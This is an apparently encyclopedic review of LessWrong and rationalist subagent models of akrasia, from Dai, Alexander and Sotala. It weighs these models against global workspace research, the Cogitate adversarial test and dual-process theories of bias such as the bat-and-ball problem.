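# Multiagent models of motivation and akrasia in rationalist writing

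## How rationalist writers came to describe the mind as many agents

Akrasia is a Greek word for acting against one's own better judgment, and the usual examples are small. In the LessWrong post *Akrasia as a collective action problem*, a woman named Maud sets her alarm for 6 AM, intending to get up early, but hits the snooze button repeatedly when it goes off. Nobody is stopping her from getting up, and she has learned nothing overnight that makes getting up early a worse plan.

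It is hard to say what Maud wants if we model her as one agent with one set of goals. If she prefers to sleep in, she had no reason to set the alarm, and if she prefers to get up, she is failing at something well within her power. Her preferences may have changed while she slept, but by evening they have changed back and she sets the alarm again. A model whose goals flip twice a day to fit whatever she does no longer explains her behavior.

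Writers on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence, have responded by describing a mind like Maud's as several parts with differing beliefs and goals, and they attribute procrastination to conflict among those parts. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) uses the same vocabulary. Its workshops teach reasoning and motivation techniques, including Internal Double Crux, a written dialogue between two conflicting parts of oneself. The interest was practical from early on. In *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, the LessWrong user ciphergoth reported the impression that many of the site's readers cared more about defeating akrasia than about anything else.

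### Terms

In this literature, an agent is anything that one can usefully describe as having beliefs and goals and acting on its beliefs to reach its goals. A person who wants coffee, believes the corner shop is open and walks there is behaving like an agent. People disagree about how simple something can be and still qualify. In the discussion under Wei Dai's *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009), one commenter argued that a physical description of the world contains no preferences and that people read them into it. Another answered that some cases are clear-cut, such as a thermostat, whose physics closely matches a function measuring the gap between the actual temperature and a target. Calling part of a mind an agent implies less about it when the standard for agency is lower.

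A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a perfectly consistent chooser acts as if maximizing that number. If someone chooses coffee over tea and tea over water, values of 3 for coffee, 2 for tea and 1 for water describe those choices. If the same person also chooses water over coffee, no numbers will work, because water would have to score both lower and higher than coffee.

A system is coherent if its preferences and choices are consistent, so that it does not knowingly pass up a better way to reach its goals. Kaj Sotala, whose essays supply much of the model that later sections examine, illustrates this with household chores in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* (2019). He might do them in an order that wastes time, but if someone pointed out a quicker order, he would probably just say "oh" and adopt it. That kind of lapse ends once the person notices it, whereas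 Maud's persists, which is what makes it akrasia. Under the definition in LessWrong Wiki's *Akrasia*, a person who puts off a task that is not in their interest to finish is procrastinating without akrasia.

A subagent, or part, is a component of a mind that a writer describes as having its own beliefs and goals. An everyday example is "Part of me wants to go to the party and part of me wants to stay home."

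### The models of 2009 and 2010

The idea is older than LessWrong. In *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky described the mind as a collection of agencies that can influence one another only indirectly. Sotala quotes at length Minsky's story of staying awake to work on a problem by imagining that a rival was about to solve it, so that "Work" used "Anger" to hold off "Sleep". On LessWrong, the earliest essay in the topic index *Subagents* is one by Eliezer Yudkowsky from October 2008, about which parts of a person count as "me".

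Dai's December 2009 post describes a toy agent made of two subagents. The "master" represents the unconscious parts of a human mind and wants health, sex, status and power. The "slave" represents the conscious parts and wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and whatever else the master has assigned to it. The slave alone controls what the agent does, but the master steers it by delivering pleasure and pain and by rewriting its goals, usually without the slave noticing. In Dai's example, a number theorist has a sudden revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that politics and philanthropy matter more. This feels like insight to the number theorist, but it happens because the master has found a better route to status.

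Dai thought this arrangement would explain several oddities of human behavior. People want pleasure but recoil from the idea of having it wired directly into their brains. They sincerely deny that they seek status, and they often drop their altruistic aims once they have secured power. Their passions range from model trains to astronomy and change for no reason they can name. One commenter objected that this account gives the master too much control, because torture would not hurt if the master could withhold pain whenever pain did not serve its ends.

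Dai wanted to do more than explain behavior. Some of his readers hoped to extract human preferences and put them into a well-defined, rational form, and he wanted to know whose preferences they would extract from an agent like this one. If they treated the agent as a whole, the master's goals would be the real ones and the conscious person would be just a subroutine. If they took only the slave's goals, the answer would depend on when they asked. Dai also mentioned a compromise between the two, but said he did not understand the rationale for it. He said that the model ignored akrasia.

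Seven months later, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to fill this gap in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents* (Alexander, 2010). He renamed the parts U, for unconscious, and C, for conscious, and moved control of action from C to U. C still controls speech and works rather like a public relations agency. Other people would disapprove of many of U's drives, so U benefits from a spokesman who sincerely believes in love, compassion and honor. But a person who never acted on their stated principles would soon lose their allies, and C would eventually notice that it was not in charge. U therefore acts on C's principles often enough to convince other people and C, as long as this doesn't require giving up too much of what U wants. Akrasia covers the remaining cases, in which U declines to pursue C's goals.

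Alexander's best illustration is that he once crossed the street to avoid a beggar. A single agent would have little reason to do this, since he could give the man money if he wanted to and walk past if he didn't. In the model, crossing the street lets U keep the money without C having to face its own refusal. After thinking this through, Alexander expected to do it less in future.

He wrote that the model explained one type of akrasia and that at least two others had separate causes, namely hyperbolic discounting (a steep preference for immediate rewards) and the way the brain happens to be built. He also could not predict when C would openly criticize U, as when a nervous flyer calls his own fear stupid.

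The support for the model was introspection and anecdote, and readers who questioned it made little progress. One reasoned that, if the model were right, people should suffer less akrasia when their reputation depends on reaching a goal than when it depends on being seen to work toward it, but could not tell from their own life whether this was true. Another compared the model to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once added to save a wrong theory of the planets, and thought it would have been much easier for evolution to improve lying than to create consciousness for the purpose. Alexander replied that he knew of no other model that tried to explain mental conflict comprehensively without dismissing the hard parts, which is a reason to keep working on the model but a weak reason to believe it.

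*Akrasia as a collective action problem*, from later in 2010, instead divides a person by time, so that its subagents are Maud at different hours. If Maud gets up at 6, MorningMaud bears the whole burden, while the benefit spreads over all the Mauds of the rest of the day. So MorningMaud, who makes the decision, has the least to gain from making it well. Sleeping in harms the later Mauds, and economists call this kind of harm a negative externality, like factory smoke that settles on the neighbors.

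The remedies also come from economics and politics. Maud can "legislate" by ordering herself out of bed through willpower, which takes a lot of effort and does not always work. She can "negotiate" by offering MorningMaud a hot shower or one lie-in a week. Or she can "deputize" a friend to hold her to her plan. The post leaves open whether the analogy does more than rename the terms of the subagent theory. The doubt is fair, since a hot shower would also tempt an undivided person who likes hot showers. But the analogy does add an explanation of the conflict that requires no deceit or unconscious schemer, which is that the drawbacks and benefits come at different times.

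### Sotala's sequence

By the end of the decade, talk of subagents was common in the community. However, a LessWrong moderator commented on *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* that nobody had written up the approach in a form that others could build on or criticize in detail. Sotala set out to write it up in January 2019, with support from the Foundational Research Institute. His series, *Multiagent Models of Mind*, tries to break down the brain's functioning into subsystems that communicate partly through consciousness.

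Sotala's *Sequence introduction* (2019) opens with the claim that "agent" is a leaky abstraction when applied to people. In computer science, an abstraction hides details so that one can reason about something simpler, and it "leaks" when those details start to matter. For example, a program can treat a file on a distant server as if it were on the local disk until the network fails and the programmer has to take the network into account. Describing Maud as someone who wants to get up early works in the same way. It predicts that she will set the alarm and be annoyed at 9 AM, but it fails at 6 AM, when what she does depends on details the description left out.

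LessWrong's founding essays, known as the Sequences, explained failures of rationality largely as cognitive biases. In retrospect, Sotala called this their biggest flaw. He argued that people naturally look to biases to explain error if they assume that humans are goal-directed agents, and that learning about biases had not made people substantially more effective. He gave no measurements to support this judgment.

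His replacement has a number of working parts, which come from neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation:

- a shared workspace, roughly the current content of consciousness, through which subagents exchange information;
- subagents with different priorities, including "protectors", which act to prevent outcomes that were once catastrophic;
- competition for control of behavior, in which subsystems submit "bids" for actions, so that akrasia amounts to disagreement among subagents about what to do;
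- introspective awareness, which lets a person notice a thought or emotion as a mental event and not mistake it for a fact about the world;
- deliberate reasoning, which Sotala treats as a way of chaining the outputs of several subagents together in working memory;
- memory networks that have failed to integrate with one another, with everyday procrastination at the mild end of a continuum and dissociative identity disorder at the severe end;
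- methods for revising emotional beliefs and settling conflicts between subagents, drawn from therapy and from meditation.

He also sketched a social side to the theory, which he had not yet written up. Someone whose identity depends on being good at a skill has an incentive not to notice evidence to the contrary, and subagents might keep that evidence out of awareness. On this point the sequence comes close to Alexander's 2010 model.

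Some of these components have more scientific support than others. The workspace comes from established consciousness research. The division into protectors and similar roles comes from Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that Sotala recommended based on his own experience and that of several acquaintances. He admitted that the therapy had put him off for a long time because it sounded fake. He responded by rebuilding something like it from mechanisms that researchers had already demonstrated in machine learning, which shows that a mind could work this way, but not that human minds do.

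### The objection that each part becomes a small person

The most persistent complaint about these models goes back to the comments on Alexander's post. A reader called JanetK wrote that she had one mind, and that she was aware of some of its activity but not the rest. When asked whether she ever experienced akrasia, she said that she did, but that it showed only that she was sometimes conflicted. Another reader, torekp, argued that dividing the mind into conscious and unconscious is harmless, like any division into a category and everything else. The mistake, in torekp's view, is to credit the unconscious with the unity and sophisticated planning that we ordinarily attribute to the conscious mind.

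The objection is that we can't explain how a person comes to pursue goals by saying that a part inside them pursues goals with cunning and foresight, because we would then have to explain how the part does it. Alexander's U is open to this objection because it weighs reputations, deceives C and cripples C's reasoning for its own advantage. A commenter on *Akrasia as a collective action problem* made the same point against MorningMaud. He wrote that groups of neurons do compete, for instance over which way to see an ambiguous drawing of a cube, but that nobody should imagine those groups negotiating.

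A theory of parts can avoid needing a further mind to explain each part if the parts are much simpler than the person they add up to. In one of Sotala's examples, the "subagent" is only the neural pattern behind a habit, which reacts to boredom by producing an intention to look at the phone. Michael Vassar, replying under Alexander's post, suggested that a brain contains some systems that are agents in the way animals are and others that only react in stereotyped ways. Alexander later moved toward simpler parts. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, he pictures a planning module competing with lower-level instincts, where the winner depends on hard-coded rules and on which side past rewards have reinforced more, though he adds that he does not know how true this is.

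### Three strengths of claim

The claim that the mind has parts can mean quite different things, each of which would need different evidence. Sotala's short definition of subagents on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for AI alignment research, allows several readings.

On the figurative reading, talk of parts is a way of speaking that helps people think about themselves. The LessWrong writer Alicorn took roughly this view in *Living Luminously* (2010), which calls representing oneself as multiple agents "a handy trick" for dealing with inner tensions. Maud might find it useful to ask what her sleepy side is worried about. This reading makes no claim about the brain, so it can be tested only by whether people who use the trick do better than people who use a different one.

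On the belief-set reading, parts are different sets of beliefs, which a single system accesses one at a time. Colin Martindale proposed a similar idea in psychology, that of "executive subselves", only one of which can be in control at any moment. A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) describes Martindale's view alongside a case of his own: for months after a stay in Italy, he would break into Italian and expansive gestures whenever he drank a glass of wine. On this reading there is only one Maud, but a warm bed calls up one set of expectations and the evening another, and at 6 AM she is hardly aware of her reasons for getting up. The reading predicts that cues and settings will change what a person believes and wants, but not that one set of beliefs will scheme against another. A reader of Sotala's akrasia post reached a view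 between this one and the next, in which hidden beliefs and goals are the basic units and the feeling of a subagent results when the brain acts on them in the background.

The process reading makes the strongest claim, that parts are processes running at the same time, each pursuing its own outcome. Something in Maud presses for sleep while something else presses for getting up. Dai's master and Alexander's U are parts of this kind, as are Sotala's protectors if taken literally. Evidence for this reading would have to show that the part itself pursues a goal, above all by finding a new route when the old one is blocked. Showing that people feel torn is not enough, because all three readings allow for that. If Maud puts the alarm clock on the far side of the room and gets up as planned, her snoozing was probably a habit tied to a button within reach. If she starts forgetting to set the alarm,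 that is some evidence of a part that wants her to sleep.

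## How a shared workspace could connect the parts

If a mind consists of parts that run side by side, those parts need a way to exchange information. Maud made her plan in the evening, and it can help her at 6 AM only if it reaches whatever moves her hand toward the snooze button. In Sotala's account, parts communicate partly through consciousness. He takes this idea from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux later worked out which brain networks could do what Baars described, and their version is called the global neuronal workspace.

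*AI and Consciousness*, a book draft by a philosopher who otherwise doubts how much the experts know, calls global workspace theory "probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness". Sotala drew on Dehaene's 2014 book *Consciousness and the Brain*, which he summarized for LessWrong in *Book Summary* (2019).

### From many unconscious processes to one conscious content

Dehaene's theory is about "consciousness" in the narrow sense of conscious access, which means that information enters awareness and the person can report it. Someone can be awake and paying close attention to a screen but still lack conscious access to a picture that flashes by too quickly. Dehaene leaves the philosophical questions for later.

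The theory starts from specialized brain systems that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness, and can do a surprising amount of processing there. In priming experiments, researchers flash a word such as "radio" between meaningless shapes, so briefly that nobody sees it. People then classify a visible "RADIO" faster and with fewer mistakes. The shape of the letters can't explain this, since "a" and "A" look quite different. Nor can the letters alone, since a hidden "anger" doesn't help people classify "RANGE". Hidden numbers have a similar effect. When people judge whether a visible 4 is larger or smaller than 5, a hidden 4 helps most, a hidden 3 helps less and a hidden 2 helps least, so some process must have registered roughly how large the hidden number was.

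The signals from these systems compete to enter the workspace, which holds one item at a time. The attentional blink is one sign of this limit. Researchers show people a rapid stream of digits with a few letters in it and ask them to remember the letters. If a second letter follows quickly after the first, people may not notice it. Dehaene's explanation is that the first letter still occupies the workspace, and the signal from the second fades before it can enter.

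In the theory, ignition is the sudden growth of a signal that wins the competition. Sotala compares it to applause, where a few people clap, others join in, and each person keeps going because the rest do. If too few people clap, the applause dies out, but past a certain number the whole audience takes part. Similarly, brain activity sustains itself once enough neurons excite one another.

Ignition spreads through long-distance neurons that join many regions. Early visual areas connect mostly to their neighbors, but higher areas of the cortex connect to one another in both directions, and to structures involved in memory, attention and choosing actions. Once a signal reaches this network, the network broadcasts its content to all of these systems at about the same time. A stimulus takes at least a third of a second to get this far.

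The systems that receive the broadcast then change what comes next, and a new cycle begins. Someone multiplying 12 by 13 may work out 120, hold on to it, work out 36 and add the two. According to Dehaene, people can chain steps like this only with conscious content. When researchers flash a digit too briefly to be seen and ask people to guess, people can often name the digit or add 2 to it. But if they have to add 2 and then decide whether the result is larger than 5, they do no better than chance.

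### Comparing a seen word with the same word unseen

Masking experiments provide much of the evidence for ignition, because they can hold the stimulus fixed while awareness varies. A participant watches geometric shapes on a screen. A word briefly replaces them, and then the shapes return. When the word appears for around 40 milliseconds, nobody sees it. At around 50 milliseconds, people see it about half the time, though the exact point differs from person to person. They report seeing either the whole word or nothing, rather than gradually more of it as the duration increases.

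In the experiments that Dehaene describes, the word stayed on the screen for 43 milliseconds, and he compared brain activity between trials where people saw it and trials where they did not. The unseen word still produced a clearly detectable response in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, but this response weakened as it moved forward through the brain. When people saw the word, the response grew as it spread to parts of the parietal and prefrontal lobes, and activity in distant regions rose and fell together. Sounds give the same pattern. When researchers make a pulse of sound so quiet that people hear it half the time, an unheard pulse activates only the cortex around the primary auditory area, while a heard one also activates parietal and prefrontal regions.

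This comparison doesn't show whether the widespread activity is part of becoming aware or only a consequence of it, so researchers have interfered with the activity by applying magnetic pulses to the head. One pulse can make people see movement that isn't there. If researchers immediately apply a second pulse, meant to stop the signal from reaching the workspace, people report no movement.

Sotala asked how far to trust these results, since Dehaene wrote the book before psychologists learned how many of their published findings fail to replicate. He noted that a large 2015 replication project had reproduced 50% of recent cognitive psychology results, compared with 25% in social psychology, and that researchers had repeated some of the book's experiments. He expected the broad picture to be right, with some details wrong.

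### How parts read the workspace, write to it and block it

The specialists described so far are processes that do things like recognize a word or estimate a number. At the end of his summary, Sotala suggests treating such systems as "literally technically subagents". Each subagent reads the workspace by responding to the kind of content it deals with, and can write to the workspace by changing its content. Together, the subagents can attend to only one thing at a time.

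Sotala gave the details in *Subagents, neural Turing machines, thought selection, and blindspots* (2019), which uses a model from computer science called a production system. This is a program with a working memory and many if-then rules. One rule might replace "10 × 12" with "120" whenever it appears in the memory. If several rules apply, only one of them changes the memory, and the cycle repeats with the new contents. Following papers by Dehaene and his colleagues, he supposes that groups of neurons store something like these rules.

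To explain which rule wins, the papers borrow from research on simple decisions. Suppose someone has to tell whether dots on a screen are moving left or right. In the diffusion decision model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold for one of the answers. The model has four parameters: the threshold, any head start that one answer has, the average rate at which evidence arrives, and a fixed delay for perceiving and responding. If we ignore the noise, the time taken is:

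time = delay + (threshold − head start) ÷ rate

With a threshold of 10, a rate of 20 units per second and no delay, the decision takes 0.5 seconds. A head start of 4 cuts this to 0.3 seconds.

Sotala applies the same race to thoughts. Rules gain support from whatever is in working memory, and the first to reach its threshold determines the next thought. If the outcome seems good, the brain strengthens the connections that led to it, so the same rule gains support faster in similar situations. He then adds a second level of his own, at which evidence builds up over many successive thoughts until the person acts. For example, someone choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar might recall how each has tasted and how they felt afterwards. The paper he relies on most describes only one race, which can end by triggering a movement, among other results.

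With two levels, whatever controls the next thought also controls much of the evidence behind the next action. In Sotala's example, a person wonders whether to trust a friend in a risky venture. One subagent brings up the need for allies, and another the danger of betrayal. If either could present all its evidence, the decision might cross the threshold before the other had contributed anything. So they interrupt each other, and the person feels torn and doesn't reach a decision.

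Blind spots develop when this kind of interruption becomes automatic. Sotala quotes a LessWrong writer called Hazard, who was upset on a camping trip because the person in charge of food had forgotten half of it. Nothing could be done about it in the woods, so Hazard decided to stop feeling upset. It worked, and Hazard took this as proof of being very good at managing emotions. In Sotala's model, removing the feeling from the workspace brings relief and pride, which reinforce the rule that removed it. Eventually the rule acts at the first hint of the feeling, and the person notices neither the feeling nor its removal. Evidence of the suppression would be unpleasant too, so the rule also removes that before it can affect a decision. Maud would have a blind spot like this if the thought of how rarely she gets up at 6 disappeared every evening as she set the alarm.

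Such a mechanism requires two abilities, and there is some experimental support for each. First, the brain has to evaluate content before it becomes conscious. Electrodes in epilepsy patients have recorded increased activity near the amygdala, a structure involved in fear, in response to invisible words such as "danger" but not to neutral ones. Second, the brain has to learn from rewards without awareness. In one study, participants guessed whether pressing a button would win or lose them money, and a shape they never consciously saw indicated the answer. They ended up choosing correctly 63% of the time.

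However, none of the experiments Sotala describes shows these abilities combining to keep an unwelcome subject out of awareness. People miss masked words because the words appear briefly and other shapes follow them, and they miss the second letter in the attentional blink because they are still occupied with the first. Neither effect depends on whether the person would rather not know. Sotala also quotes a review according to which negative information tends to capture attention, so a blind spot would have to overcome that tendency. If people learn to block unwelcome subjects, they should need longer exposures to see words about those subjects than to see equally familiar words about other things. Without such a result, the model's main support is that it fits stories like Hazard's.

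### The test against a rival theory

The Cogitate Consortium ran the largest test of neuronal workspace theory, comparing it with integrated information theory. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and places that network toward the back of the brain. Workspace theory gives a necessary role to the prefrontal cortex, at the front. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) described the plan two years before the results came out. Dehaene and leading supporters of integrated information theory helped write it and agreed in advance on what would count as a failure. Researchers neutral between the theories collected and analyzed the data.

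Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025). Of the 256 participants, 120 had fMRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain; 102 had MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields; and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. They all watched a series of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols and pressed a button when they saw certain targets. Each picture faced left, right or forward and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block, half of the pictures came from categories that were irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could separate brain activity related to seeing a picture from activity related to the task.

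Unlike the masking experiments, this study used only pictures that people could see clearly. It tested whether activity in each theory's proposed brain regions reflects what people see, for as long as they see it.

The first prediction of workspace theory was that prefrontal activity would carry the content of experience. The researchers trained software to identify what was on the screen from brain activity alone. It could tell faces from objects using prefrontal activity, but mostly failed to tell which way a face was pointing:

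| Task for the software | Method | Back of the brain | Prefrontal cortex | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face or object | Electrodes | over 95% | about 70% | 50% |
| Face or object | fMRI | about 75% | about 60% | 50% |
| Direction of a face | Electrodes | about 95% | no better than chance | 33% |
| Direction of a face | fMRI | about 45% | no better than chance | 33% |
| Direction of a face | MEG | about 75% | about 35% | 33% |

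The last prefrontal figure may reflect signals leaking in from areas further back. The electrodes also detected no prefrontal information about which particular face or object people were looking at.

The second prediction was that the prefrontal cortex would ignite twice, once when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared, because the blank screen is new content that should update the workspace. Of the 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 picked up the first response, but in the main analysis none showed a response at both the start and the end. The same analysis found this pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so it was capable of detecting it.

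The third prediction was that activity in the prefrontal cortex would briefly synchronize with activity in areas that respond selectively to faces or objects. The measure the researchers had chosen in advance didn't show this, but a different measure they added later did, in the electrode data and at the predicted time. Integrated information theory also failed an important test, because the sustained synchrony it predicted at the back of the brain did not appear.

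Defenders of workspace theory replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'*. They stress that ignition did occur within the predicted time after a picture appeared, even when the picture was irrelevant to the task. They also argue that a study with only visible pictures can't test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. They are right about this, and the masking results still stand. But the missing second ignition remains a problem, since the theory's supporters had agreed to that prediction in advance.

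In a lecture, Dehaene (2026) presented evidence that prefrontal activity reflects what is perceived and is not just a by-product of deciding or reporting. Monkeys viewed an ambiguous display that could seem to move up or down, and their eye movements revealed which direction they saw without their having to report it. Some prefrontal neurons responded to perceived upward motion and others to downward motion. This suggests that the prefrontal cortex can represent more than broad categories, and that methods which pool the activity of many neurons could miss such detail. The experiment does not address the second ignition.

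Other follow-up work from 2026 mostly prepares for more tests. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for testing both theories in non-human primates and mice. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* makes part of the consortium's data available for other researchers to reanalyze. In their review *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) conclude that neither theory's central prediction was fully supported. They add that several other theories make some of the same predictions, so a failed prediction counts against all of them and does little to distinguish between them.

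These results do limited damage to Sotala's model. Ferrante and colleagues point out that theorists can revise their claims about brain regions and keep the computational core, which here is a workspace with limited capacity that broadcasts to many systems. Sotala's model relies mainly on this core. Parts could coordinate quite well through a workspace that carried "a face" but not the direction it was pointing. The missing second ignition is more of a problem for him, because his model needs some event in the brain each time the content changes.

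### Whether the specialists have goals of their own

Workspace theory would not fully support Sotala's model even if the theory were right in every detail. It describes specialists that process information in parallel and a single content that all of them receive. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala sums up the mind as a collection of subagents "with different goals, and no straightforward hierarchy". He adds the different goals. A system that recognizes words has a function, but it doesn't necessarily want anything or resist another system that gets in its way.

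The experiments in Dehaene's book do not supply the goals either. The participants who learned from hidden shapes were trying to win money, and Sotala remarks that such tasks mostly involve goals that would fit within a single motivational system. For conflict, he turns to a separate theory, PRISM, in which one function of consciousness is to resolve conflicts between plans for moving the skeletal muscles. For example, someone carrying a very hot cup of tea may want both to drop it and to get it to the table.

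Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige review this line of work, known as supramodular interaction theory. They report that people who hold incompatible intentions to move describe stronger subjective effects than people whose intentions are compatible, but they find little support from brain imaging. They add that circuits in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, can release one action and suppress its competitors without conscious access. Workspace theorists explain the broadcast as a source of flexibility, not as a way of settling disputes. So a person could have either competing drives or a workspace without having the other.

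The experiments on unconscious processing are evidence against parts that scheme outside awareness, as Alexander's U and Dai's master do. If unconscious processes can't add 2 to a digit and then compare the result with 5, it is hard to see how they could manage a deception. They would need the workspace to chain the steps together, and the person would then be aware of the plan. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a digit flashed for a few hundredths of a second leaves only a weak trace, whereas hunger or an old fear may drive much stronger processing. *Multiagent Models of Mind* also allows for other channels, since it says subsystems communicate only "in part" through the workspace. Still, the results fit better with parts that resemble learned rules. A rule that pushes away the thought of getting up could keep Maud in bed for years without any part of her having planned it.

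## Two systems or many parts as an explanation of bias

Before Sotala wrote about parts, a popular view on LessWrong divided the mind into two systems. In 1999 the psychologist Keith Stanovich noted that several fields had separately distinguished fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. He called them System 1 and System 2, and Daniel Kahneman made the names famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Such accounts are known as dual-process theories, and Güss and Powell (2026) still place them among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology.

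### The bat and the ball

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1, so:

x + (x + 1) = 1.10, which gives 2x = 0.10 and x = 0.05

In the bat and ball problem, the correct answer is that the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The LessWrong post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* cites an analysis of 118 studies in which only 32% of participants answered correctly.

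Kahneman argues that System 1 supplies a default answer, which System 2 may or may not correct. People avoid mental effort when they can, so most accept the 10 cents. Those who answer 5 cents also thought of 10 first, but stopped to check.

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, defend a more careful version. They refer to Type 1 and Type 2 processes because "System 1" covers many separate systems in the brain. Type 2 processes use working memory, the small store that holds information while a person works with it. These processes also support hypothetical thinking, which requires keeping a supposition apart from what one believes. For example, someone can imagine knocking an apple out of a tree without believing that it has fallen. Type 1 processes run automatically once triggered and don't need working memory. They are usually also fast and unconscious,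 but Evans and Stanovich leave these features out of the definition.

They also deny that Type 1 processes are always the cause of errors. Intuition works well where people have had practice with useful cues, but badly where such cues are missing or where someone else has arranged them for profit, as in a supermarket.

### From two kinds of thinking to two sets of motives

Sotala wrote *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* (2019) partly to challenge how people on LessWrong used dual-process theory. They treated System 1 as biased and System 2 as logical, and some identified with one system more than the other. This view can easily lead people to treat System 1 as the source of desire and System 2 as the source of judgment.

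On the two-system view, akrasia works like the bat-and-ball problem. Maud's System 1 produces the impulse to stay in bed, and her System 2 recognizes that she should get up but is too slow or too lazy to override it. The obvious remedy is for Maud to try harder to control herself. One reader commented that the two-system scheme had for some time served as "scientific validation" for a coercive attitude toward themselves, which caused them a lot of pain. They also thought the scheme encourages people to confuse motives with cognitive capacities.

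The confusion has some basis in the theory. In Stanovich's version, the autonomous systems have simple goals of their own, which they pursue unless a higher level of control inhibits them. But a person can pursue any goal with either type of process. If Maud lies in bed working out that she could skip breakfast, catch the later bus and still be on time, she is using Type 2 thinking to stay in bed. If she has got up at 6 for so many years that she is on her feet before she thinks about it, a Type 1 process is carrying out her better judgment. So the type of process doesn't explain why Maud acts on one goal rather than the other.

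### System 2 as a sequence of fast steps

Sotala accepts Evans and Stanovich's definition but draws a conclusion from it that they don't mention. Working memory can't solve a problem by itself, because something has to put information into it and change that information. In his view, Type 1 processes do most of this. In mental multiplication, for example, a single step can be nearly as automatic as seeing that 2 + 2 is 4, and the hard part is remembering the question and the results so far. Type 2 thinking is therefore largely a series of Type 1 steps linked through working memory, as in Dehaene's account of the workspace.

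We can apply this to the bat and ball:

1. Reading the problem brings 10 cents to mind.
2. Something about the problem, perhaps the memory of similar trick questions, triggers a habit of checking. Working memory now holds 10 cents as a supposition.
3. Adding $1 gives $1.10 for the bat, and adding the ball gives $1.20.
4. Comparing this with the $1.10 in the question shows that the total is 10 cents too high.
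5. Lowering the price of the ball also lowers the price of the bat, so taking 5 cents off each removes the excess.

Most of these steps are easy enough to be nearly automatic. A person can still fail because nothing triggers the check, because they lose track of a number, or because they don't know what to do about the extra 10 cents. The two-system account mainly emphasizes the first cause.

Because arithmetic might suit his argument unusually well, Sotala also went through the first ten examples of System 2 activity in Kahneman's book. He suggested, for instance, that a person counting the letter "a" on a page recognizes each "a" automatically and adds one to a number in working memory. He was less sure how people search their memory to identify a surprising sound. He based these breakdowns largely on introspection, so they show only that his account can cover a wide range of tasks.

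The account also implies that correcting a bias takes more than effort. Suppose someone is asked how popular the president will be in six months, and the first answer that comes to mind is how popular the president is today. To correct this, they have to recognize that people tend to make this mistake with this kind of question, know a better way to answer it, and have already learned to use that method in such cases. They could also learn a bad rule and apply it carefully.

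Sotala's version also helps with a problem that De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, raises for the usual theory. If System 2 steps in when its answer conflicts with System 1's, it must already have been running to produce that answer. Sotala quotes the psychologist Jonathan Evans, who compares Type 2 systems to "ad hoc committees" that some rapid, preconscious process puts together for each problem. On this view, no supervisor has to know the right answer in advance, but we still need to explain why a committee forms in some cases and not others.

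### Whether the features form two clusters

In popular descriptions of the two systems, System 1 is unconscious, unintentional, uncontrollable and efficient, and System 2 is the reverse. In 2018 the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued that nobody had shown that these features occur together. Sotala repeats some of their counterexamples. A skilled typist isn't aware of each keystroke, but types intentionally. People can't help thinking of the answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem, but they only think of it if they are trying to solve the problem.

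Five dual-process theorists replied in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018) that they had already given up the view being criticized. They argued that a dual-process theory needs only one feature that separates the two types, and that the other features don't have to correlate with it. Melnikoff and Bargh responded in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) that a feature which correlates with nothing else can't predict anything. They also quoted recent papers in which the same theorists still described Type 1 processes as fast and autonomous and Type 2 processes as slow and demanding.

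The quotations are embarrassing, but the theory does make predictions. If Type 2 thinking needs working memory, giving people something else to remember should interfere with it. Evans and Stanovich cite experiments in which it did. Participants judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises. People tend to accept invalid arguments when they find the conclusion believable. In three earlier experiments, they accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. When participants had to remember something else or answer quickly, they relied less on logic and more on believability. If they had simply been guessing, they would have relied less on both.

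### Two answers to the same question

The two-system account of the bat and ball also implies that people who end up with the right answer usually start with the wrong one. Bago and De Neys (2017) tested this in *Fast logic?* by asking participants to answer each problem twice. Participants first gave whatever answer came to mind, then saw the problem again and could think for as long as they liked.

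The researchers ran four experiments with about 100 people in each. In the first, they only told people to answer quickly. In the second, they gave people 3 seconds, roughly how long others had needed just to read the problem and click an answer. In the third, participants had to remember a pattern of dots while giving their first answer, and the fourth combined the dot task with the time limit.

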